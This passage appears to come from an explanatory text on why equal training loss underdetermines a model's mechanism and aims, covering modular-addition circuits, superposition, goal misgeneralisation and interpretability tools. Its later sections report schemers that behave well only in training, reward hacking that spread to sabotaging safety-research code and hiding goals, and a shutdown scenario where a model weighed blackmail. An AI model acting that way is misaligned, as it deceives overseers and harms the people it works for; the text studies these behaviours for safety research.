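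Training can favour one model over another even when their losses are equal. Weight decay favours small weights, and gradients depend on the internal calculation as well as on the outputs. The learning rate can also rule out one setting of the weights and allow another that computes the same function, as in the two-weight network. But nothing guarantees that these influences favour the mechanism the programmer had in mind.

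### Three ways for equal models to differ

Some models with equal losses differ only in how their neurons are numbered. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small Transformer with 512 hidden neurons in one layer. These neurons can be put in 512!, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶, different orders, and the model does the same calculation in every order if each neuron keeps its weights. These differences don't matter for understanding how the model works.

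Two models can give the same output for every possible input but calculate it differently. One person may work out 6 × 15 by adding 15 six times, and another by adding 60 and 30. Their answers alone can't show which method each person used.

Models can also agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the function |x| as an example. On inputs between −1 and 1, it is identical to a triangle wave that repeats forever. Even two tiny ReLU networks can differ in this way:

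A(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)
B(x) = 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x + 1) + 1

A and B both equal |x| for every input between −1 and 1, so if all the training inputs lie in that range, both have a training loss of zero. At x = −3, A gives 3 and B gives 1. A test set from the same range as the training data would not reveal this difference.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied far more on images with certain distortions, such as pixelation. A copy's score on the ordinary test therefore revealed little about how well it would classify distorted images compared with the other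 copies.

### Addition by rotation

Modular addition is the best-studied example of how a network's mechanism can differ from what you would expect from its scores. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number P, called the modulus. Hours on a clock work this way with P = 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

Nanda and colleagues used P = 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs, and trained the network on 30 per cent of them. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Training accuracy was perfect before and after the change, so nobody could tell from it whether the network had memorised the answers or learned to add.

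The network that could add did so by rotation. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, so it has (0.5, −0.866) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. The rules for adding angles are

cos(α + β) = cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α·cos β + cos α·sin β

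They give 0.866 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this result. The correct answer, 1, gets a score of 1. The answer 2 gets 0.866, and the answer 7, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network therefore uses five circles, on which counting up by one moves 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places. These step sizes are the circles' frequencies. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. When they removed all the others, performance improved slightly. This is strong evidence that the network uses rotation, rather than merely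 producing outputs that fit the description.

In these experiments, weight decay strongly influenced whether the network memorised or used rotation, since the network did not grok without regularisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that the general mechanism can give answers as confident as memorisation does, with smaller weights. If so, weight decay favours the general mechanism even though both mechanisms answer every training pair correctly.

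### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this rotation the "clock" algorithm and reports that similar networks can use another, the "pizza" algorithm. The pizza algorithm also puts the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, as the first three rows show for a sum of 1 on a 12-hour clock.

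| Pair | Clock: sum of angles | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Distance of midpoint from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 390°, same as 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 5 + 8 | 390°, same as 30° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 9 + 3 | 360°, same as 0° | none | 0 |
| 10 + 4 | 420°, same as 60° | none | 0 |

Doubling either 15 or 195 degrees gives the position of 1 o'clock. A network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, each of which two ReLU neurons can compute. For 10 + 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.067). One combination of absolute values is |0.25| − |0.067| = 0.183, and another is (|0.25 + 0.067| − |0.25 − 0.067|)/√2 = 0.095. The point (0.183, 0.095) lies at about 27 degrees, and the nearest hour is 1 o'clock. The pizza algorithm needs only sums and absolute values, whereas the clock algorithm has to multiply a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other.

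The last two rows show the weakness of the pizza algorithm. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, so the algorithm cannot distinguish 9 + 3 from 10 + 4, although their sums differ. Zhong and colleagues used P = 59, which has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. When they kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. The full network overcomes these errors by combining several circles, because different pairs are nearly opposite on each.

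Zhong and colleagues tested what determines which algorithm a Transformer learns by varying how freely it could use attention. Networks with fixed, equal attention showed signs of the pizza algorithm, while those with ordinary attention showed signs of the clock algorithm. The switch was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. All these networks had perfect validation accuracy.

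Many networks did not fit either description. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent in networks with two to four layers. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the others may have used imperfect circles. But some clearly used other arrangements, including lines and three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not determine how those networks add.

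### Whether they are really different

Two later papers dispute how different the clock and the pizza are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 90. For example, a number with remainder 3 after division by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on, and one with remainder 10 after division by 13 could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

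Each circle in a network narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on that circle, and only the correct answer is in every set. The exact theorem needs a modulus that factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13, but the approximate version also works for a prime such as 59 because its sets don't need sharp boundaries. McCracken and colleagues prove that a network can separate right from wrong answers by a clear margin using a number of circles proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. The number of circles in their trained networks grew at about that rate.

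They allow that a clock circuit and a pizza circuit could perform different calculations at a lower level. They compare the circuits to two programmers' implementations of a standard search algorithm with different data structures. Whether the programmers have written the same program depends on how much detail the description includes.

The other paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), goes further. It examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first layer after attention, the supposed clock network had the same disc-shaped arrangement as the pizza network. Its neurons also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza algorithm. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two types were almost indistinguishable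 by this measure. The paper concludes that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in these networks.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a different arrangement in networks that receive the two numbers side by side, without first adding them or mixing them through attention. These networks keep both angles separately, which gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They treat the disc and the torus as members of one family because the disc is a flattened torus. The difference might still matter to someone who wants to modify the network, because the disc loses information that the torus keeps.

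Models can also appear to work differently because of how they are analyzed. Earlier work had suggested that networks learn a messier method for modular multiplication than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent messiness to a mathematical tool suited to addition, and finds that the networks use logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. For example, the powers of 3, when divided by 7, leave every remainder from 1 to 6. Since 3² leaves 2 and 3⁴ leaves 4, the product of 2 and 4 leaves the same remainder as 3⁶, which is 1. A network can therefore multiply by adding the exponents as angles on a circle.

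The clock and the pizza are now weaker evidence that trained networks learn very different mechanisms than they seemed in 2023. The argument about the loss doesn't depend on them, though, because a network that had only memorised the training pairs also had perfect training accuracy. If nearly all training runs end with some form of rotation, the explanation must be in the architecture, the regularisation or the implicit bias. McCracken and colleagues show how much the architecture matters. For a modulus of 59, a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding (the list of numbers that stands for each input) uses about 29 frequencies, while one with a trainable embedding usually uses three to seven, and the researchers don't know why.

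### Two networks that draw the same skull

The networks for modular addition all came from gradient descent, so they may be more alike than the models gradient descent never reaches. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares a network trained with SGD to one found by a very different search. The second network came from Picbreeder, a former website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. Each image was drawn by a small neural network that took a pixel's position and distance from the centre as inputs and returned the pixel's colour. The software made random changes to the chosen networks, sometimes adding neurons, to produce the next set.

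One of the images bred in this way is a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged its network into ordinary layers, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained the new network with SGD to draw the same image. Its output looked identical to the original. The image shows the network's output at every position, so this comparison covers all the inputs the network was meant to handle.

The two networks were very different inside. In the evolved one, symmetric patterns appeared in the early layers, and later layers built both halves of the skull from them. Some neurons corresponded to recognisable features, such as the eyes or mouth. In the SGD network, most neurons showed irregular patches, and the two sides of the image became symmetric only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas in the SGD network it distorted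 the image in ways that made no visual sense.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate pieces, and entangled because a change to one feature disturbs others. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent features stay separate.

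The difference has practical consequences when training continues. Suppose a network that computes |x| should now compute 2|x|, but the new training data contain only positive inputs. If the network computes k·A(x), training k alone changes it from 1 to 2, which also gives the right answers for negative inputs. Gradient descent on B's output weights and bias instead leads to

(8/3)·max(0, x) − (2/3)·max(0, x + 1) + 2/3

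This is correct for positive inputs, but at x = −1 the output falls from 1 to 0.67 when it should rise to 2. A's advantage is limited, because if gradient descent in very small steps also changes the weights inside A's hidden neurons, the slope for negative inputs rises only to about 1.4.

Lehman and Stanley, who also worked on the skull experiment, tested the effect in larger networks. They trained each network alternately on an original pattern and a variation of it, using only part of the input range, and measured how well it kept the original pattern in the rest of the range. Networks with unified representations lost much less of that pattern than networks trained from scratch with SGD, even though the two kinds fitted it about equally well. The benefit requires variations that suit the existing representation and are not too large. People designed the unified networks by hand or bred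 them by selection, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them.

### How far the skull generalises

A network that draws one small picture is very different from a language model. It was trained on a single picture of a skull, so it could not learn from other examples that skulls are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more varied data might unify a fractured representation, and suggest testing this by training a network on pictures of many skulls.

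Gradient descent may also not be the cause. When other researchers used the same evolutionary method to reproduce a fixed Picbreeder image, without people selecting images along the way, the networks were much more bloated than the originals. This suggests that aiming directly at one target matters more than how the search changes the weights. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull, and every later network inherited that symmetry. Kumar and colleagues therefore blame what they call conventional SGD, which trains a fixed architecture toward one target, and leave open whether other ways of using SGD would do better.

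The irregular patches could be an orderly representation viewed in the wrong coordinates, as happened with modular multiplication. Kumar and colleagues tested this by combining neurons into other coordinates and by changing weights in random directions, and the disorder remained. A hidden order is therefore unlikely for the skull, though these tests can't rule out every way of reading the network.

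The evidence for large models is mostly inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but failed each time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. It might have had separate mechanisms for adding different things, but outputs, right or wrong, do not show which mechanism produced them. GPT-4 did not make this error, but its success is equally compatible with one general mechanism or with more special cases.

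Nanda's network shows that training from random weights does not always produce fractured representations. It learned one compact method for all pairs through standard gradient-based training, although only after a long period of memorisation. The skull experiment shows that two networks can give the same output for every input and still be organised very differently. How often large models have fractured representations is still unknown.

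### From mechanisms to aims

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, apply the same reasoning to a model's aims. An aim here is whatever the model's behaviour consistently works towards, including in situations that training did not cover. If models with different mechanisms can perform well in training, models with different aims may be able to as well.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a game called CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Going to the end had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, so the reward could not distinguish the two goals.

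Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed the general argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They considered models that themselves search for actions that serve an internal objective, and called them mesa-optimisers. Training selects a model for its performance on the training objective, but the model's internal objective may differ if it leads to similar behaviour during training. In the most worrying case, the model understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training will not change its objective. Its loss would stay low for as long as it could not safely act otherwise.

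Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard illustrates this with a child who inherits a large company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are "saints" who want to help the child, some are "sycophants" who do whatever will please the child in the short term, and some are "schemers" with their own plans. All three might do well in a trial, so a child who can judge only by the trial might hire any of them.

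The underdetermination argument supports part of this reasoning, namely that good training performance does not prove that a model has the intended aim. Showing that a bad aim is likely, or that a model has anything as definite as an internal objective, requires further premises, and most of the criticism concerns them.

### Objections to the inference

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against assuming that a model trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. In the policy gradient, the reward only determines how strongly an update reinforces the calculations that led to an answer. The model need not represent the reward, and training cannot reinforce reward tampering if the agent never tries it. CoinRun fits this account, since the agent got its reward from coins but training reinforced running to the right.

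Turner's objection undermines the prediction that models will automatically seek reward, and with it some stories about models seizing control of their own reward signal. But good performance in training still does not show that a model has the intended aim. If reward is not the model's goal by default, people have to find out what its goal is. A model could also learn to pursue reward, because one that has many chances to exploit its grader may come to represent the grader and act on that knowledge.

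In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) dispute the argument that, since many more possible goals would lead a model to scheme than would make it sincerely helpful, a model that performs well is probably a schemer. They answer that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks never generalise.

Modular addition supports this reply. Nanda's training data left out 8,939 pairs, each with 113 possible answers. About 10¹⁸³⁵² functions therefore fit the training data, and only one of them gets all the omitted pairs right. If these functions were all equally likely, the network would almost certainly not have learned to add. It did learn, so counting functions was a very poor guide to the outcome. But the network also spent thousands of passes through the training data with a wrong function, and would have kept it without regularisation,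 so the example doesn't show that training reliably finds the intended function.

Hubinger replied that the count should be over parameter settings or programs rather than functions, with simpler ones given more weight. This version avoids predicting that networks never generalise, because simple functions take up more of the model space. But it then depends on whether harmful aims are simpler than the intended one, or take up more space, which nobody has measured for a large model. Belrose and Pope are right that a count alone does not give a probability, but their argument does not show that the probability is low.

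*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Ivan Vendrov, 2022) disputes the suggestion by Hubinger and colleagues that training might favour mesa-optimisers because a short search procedure can replace a long list of special rules. Vendrov replies that gradient descent puts little pressure on networks to be short, while the amount of calculation for each output is fixed. Search needs a lot of calculation. With ten options at each of five steps, there are 100,000 plans to compare, so a network with a few dozen layers may do better with rules of thumb.

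Some evidence counts against a strong version of this claim. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) found that a network that chooses its move in a single pass represents its own likely later moves and uses them in that choice. This is narrower than a general search over plans. Language models that write out long reasoning also avoid the limit on calculation, because each new token gives them another pass through the network. Vendrov's argument makes hidden search within one pass less likely, but an agent can have an unintended aim without any search, and the CoinRun agent's behaviour can be explained without it.

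### Same reward, different generalisation

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, tested how a model's behaviour on new tasks depends on something other than the reward. It examined reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. The researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. One trick was to make the program exit with a signal that the grader counted as success, even though the tests had not run.

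As the model learned to cheat, it also began misbehaving in ways that the training had never rewarded. In one test, where its task was to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12 per cent of cases. It also cooperated with fictional wrongdoers and reasoned about hiding its goals.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the training prompt to say that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. They suggest that the model had learned from pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad conduct. If the prompt permits cheating, training reinforces it without reinforcing that association.

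The grader rewarded nearly the same behaviour in both versions, so the reward alone cannot explain why one model generalised so much worse. The number of possible goals was also the same, which supports critics who say such counts predict little. The outcome depended on what the model had learned before and on how the prompt described its actions.

The two models saw different prompts, and the prompt is part of the input, so this is not a strict case of equal losses on the same data. The researchers also taught the model about the hacks and chose tasks where the hacks would work, so the rates of misbehaviour are not estimates for ordinary training. The tests recorded only what the models did and wrote, so they do not show whether the worse model had a lasting aim or had learned to act like a character who cheats.

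## Why the programmer cannot read the learned model

Finding out whether the worse of the two reward-hacking models had a lasting aim would require looking inside it. Anthropic's researchers had all its weights, but these are only numbers, and nobody can tell a model's aim or method by reading through them. A model is opaque in the sense that someone can inspect every weight and still not understand its mechanism, the computation that turns its inputs into outputs.

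### What is hidden

The people who train a network know its architecture, its training code and every weight, and they can record every intermediate result for any input. This is enough to understand a tiny network. Anyone who sees the weights of A(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) can work out that it computes |x|. But with the same kind of information about a language model, no one can work out how it arrives at its answers.

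*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency means knowing how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data. Someone may know that a program sorts names by merging short sorted lists into longer ones without knowing how its code does this. Someone who knows both may still miss an error in a single run, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, which is a problem for balloon-borne telescopes.

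Creel notes that machine learning involves two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. In SGD, the first is simple enough that its update rule fits on one line. The learned algorithm is opaque. Engineers know how the code multiplies inputs by weights and can log every multiplication in a run, but they don't know what procedure the multiplications carry out or what each neuron contributes to it.

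Following a run step by step doesn't fill this gap. Paul Humphreys, another philosopher, suggested that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, so checking a single token at one operation per second would take about 444 years. Creel raises the same difficulty for long programs in general, and adds that someone who checked every step might still not understand how the steps together produce the result.

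Opacity is different from secrecy, which Creel sets aside. A company that keeps its weights private prevents outsiders from studying them, but publishing the weights of the Qwen2.5 and OLMo models has not made their mechanisms any clearer. Conversely, a bank could keep a short credit formula secret even though its own staff understand it completely.

Opacity is also different from randomness. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because software draws each token at random, using probabilities that the model computes with fixed arithmetic. If the software always picks the most likely token, the answer stays the same, apart from occasional rounding effects, but the model is no easier to understand.

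### No design and no reason for one

When a programmer writes a tic-tac-toe program, its lines follow a known method and its variables have sensible names. Training produces no such lines or names. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

Handwritten software can become opaque too. Creel's example is climate models, which grow over many years as scientists join models of oceans, clouds and ice. The scientists also add local fixes that make the combined model run but have no basis in theory. But someone who wants to understand a climate model can still start with the part called "ocean circulation". A neural network has only numbered neurons, and nobody decided what each one was for.

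The programmer doesn't specify a readable structure for the model, and the loss doesn't reward one. Spreading a concept over a thousand neurons doesn't raise the loss if the outputs stay the same. Weight decay can favour compact mechanisms, but these may still be hard to recognise. Sometimes the less readable arrangement has the lower loss.

### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, so researchers cannot label each neuron with a single feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies a possible reason. Networks may represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

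Their toy model compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover x:

h = W·x
y = max(0, Wᵀ·h + b)

The loss is the mean squared difference between y and x. Suppose there are three features and only two hidden numbers, and b is zero. The model can place the features 120 degrees apart:

feature 1: (1, 0)
feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

To recover a feature, the model multiplies h by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the results. The same calculation on two directions gives 1 if they are the same and −0.5 if they are different. The −0.5 is interference, a false signal from a different feature. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) collects these values in an "interference matrix", WᵀW, here with the 1s on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else.

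| Active features | Hidden numbers h | Before removing negatives | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the output is exact. When two are active, each comes out at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

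The model could instead give features 1 and 2 a hidden number each, ignore feature 3, and always guess the same value for it. Which arrangement is better depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. The expected squared error, summed over the three features, is 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the triangle and p(1 − p) for the model that ignores feature 3 and guesses p. With p = 0.05, these are 0.004 and 0.048, so the triangle's error is about twelve times smaller. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and above that the triangle is worse.

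Superposition therefore lowers the loss when features are rare. Most features of text are rare, since few sentences mention any given bridge or chemical. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same toy model with equally important features, describes a phase in which some features overlap but the model still drops others.

The triangle is hard to read one neuron at a time. The first hidden number is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for both of the others, so a value of −0.5 could come from either. Turning all three directions by the same angle changes the hidden numbers but not the outputs, because only the angles between the directions matter. The loss is therefore the same whether or not a feature lines up with a single hidden number.

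Neurons in real networks usually apply a ReLU or a similar function to their own sums, which removes the freedom to rotate all the directions together. They can still be polysemantic, and one of the toy models developed polysemantic neurons alongside neurons with a single clear meaning, as real networks do. Elhage and colleagues expect polysemanticity to carry over from toy models to real ones, but are much less sure that geometric patterns like the triangle will.

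Larger networks can represent many more features with less interference. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, compared with −0.5 in the triangle. But each direction involves thousands of neurons, and each neuron contributes to many features.

Scale would remain a problem even if researchers had a perfect list of features. A list of 30 million features contains about 450 trillion pairs, and the features in any pair might affect each other. No one could study every pair, so researchers look for the few that matter in a particular case.

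### Tracing a single answer

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for finding those few. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model.

Researchers first train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's neuron layers. The transcoder has its own units, called features. Its loss penalises both errors and the use of many features at once, so only about a hundred features are active at each token. Researchers label a feature, for example as "Texas", by looking at the texts on which it is active.

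For a given prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 1. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. The graph also includes "error nodes", which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce and have no interpretation.

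In one prompt, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which then combined with "capital" to lead to "Austin", as well as a shortcut from "Dallas" to the answer. Because the graph describes the substitute network, they tested it on the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento".

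The method also showed that a model's description of its own reasoning can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one of which estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. A model produces such a description as it does any other output, and it can learn to repeat the many explanations of addition in its training text without adding that way itself.

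Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even their graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues tested the substitute more systematically on a smaller, 18-layer model. When they ran the substitute in place of the neuron layers, its most likely next token matched the original model's in 50 per cent of cases, excluding easy cases where the original gave the right token a probability above 80 per cent.

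The graphs are too large to understand as a whole. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent, but a pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why.

The interventions are good evidence that a step such as "Texas" matters, because they change the original model. They don't prove that the rest of the graph is right. The substitute could give the same outputs through different computations, and the original may have other mechanisms that the graph leaves out.

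### Training a model to be readable

Researchers can also change the training so that the model is easier to understand from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most weights to be zero. They trained small Transformers on Python code with AdamW, and after each update they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron had few connections, so it was harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

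They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it well. To remove a node (a neuron or one of the channels that connect layers), they fixed its value at its average over the training data. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense models.

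The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects both single and double quotation marks. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model outputs.

Gao and colleagues tested circuits by removing parts of the model. The model could still do the task with everything outside the circuit removed, but did it badly with only the circuit removed. For a circuit that counts nested brackets, they also ran a harder test, using the circuit to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit gives each opening bracket a signal and averages the signals over all the tokens so far, so it should underestimate nesting in long lists. A long nested list can even get a lower average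 than a short flat one. If the signal is 1 per bracket, two open brackets in 40 tokens average 0.05, while one open bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

This is the most complete account so far of any language model's mechanisms, but it covers very little. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. The string circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. The researchers acknowledge that replacing nodes with their average values is an imperfect test.

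Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and don't expect such models ever to match the strongest ones. To work around this, they trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with simple maps that translate between the two. In results they call preliminary, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed which mark the dense model produced.

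Later, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights have explanations of their own, and found that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models do. The same was not true of the control, a dense model with 70 million parameters. We would expect this result if superposition makes dense models hard to read, although sparse models differ from dense ones in other ways too.

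### Words a model has not said

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to read parts of a large model without training a substitute for it. At each position in a text, a Transformer keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token. The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, converts the list from an earlier layer into token scores.

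Suppose h is the list at some layer. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in h would affect the final list at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gives one matrix J for each layer. The lens multiplies h by J and then uses the model's own conversion into token scores:

lens(h) = softmax(W·norm(J·h))

W is the conversion matrix, norm rescales the list, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that, on average across contexts, h would make the model more likely to output now or later, so they need not be words it is about to output.

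For example, the word "spider" appears neither in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor in the answer, 8, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. To test whether the model used this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in h and left everything else unchanged. If the first number in h measured "spider" and the second "ant", the swap would change (3, 1, 5) into (1, 3, 5). The answer became 6, the number of legs on an ant. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

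These words account for only a small part of what the model represents. At any layer, the best combination of a few dozen lens directions explained at most 10 per cent of the variance in h. But a component that explains little of the variance can still have a large effect on behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of the unstated concepts into a part that the lens can read and a much larger remainder. Exchanging the readable part changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder.

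Some behaviour doesn't seem to use this part. While Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens directions. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but performance on multiple-choice tests and sentiment judgements hardly dropped.

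The lens can also detect things that matter for safety. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learned it would be shut down and had the means to blackmail the executive responsible. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 trials. After the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, though it still declined in most trials without that recognition.

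This comes closer to revealing a model's aims than any test of its outputs, but a reading that shows nothing wrong would not prove that a model is safe. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might not show up in the lens, just as continuing in Spanish did not. The lens also works mainly for concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, although Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

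### Missing tools or no short description

Such progress suggests that learned models may be opaque only until we have better tools for reading them. The modular-addition network looked like a mass of numbers until Nanda and colleagues described it in terms of rotation, and the networks for modular multiplication looked messy until someone used logarithms. In both cases a short description existed before anyone found it. Better methods might find such descriptions for language models too.

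On the opposing view, some mechanisms have no short description. Humphreys, whom Creel discusses, was thinking of processes in which many parts act at once and whose "interaction is its own simplest description". Gao and colleagues also allow that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

Some networks have no short complete description, which can be proved by counting. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 random yes-or-no labels, which take 1,000 bits to write out. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign the labels, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 990 bits. So however good the tools become, fewer than one assignment in a thousand has a description even 11 bits shorter than the full list.

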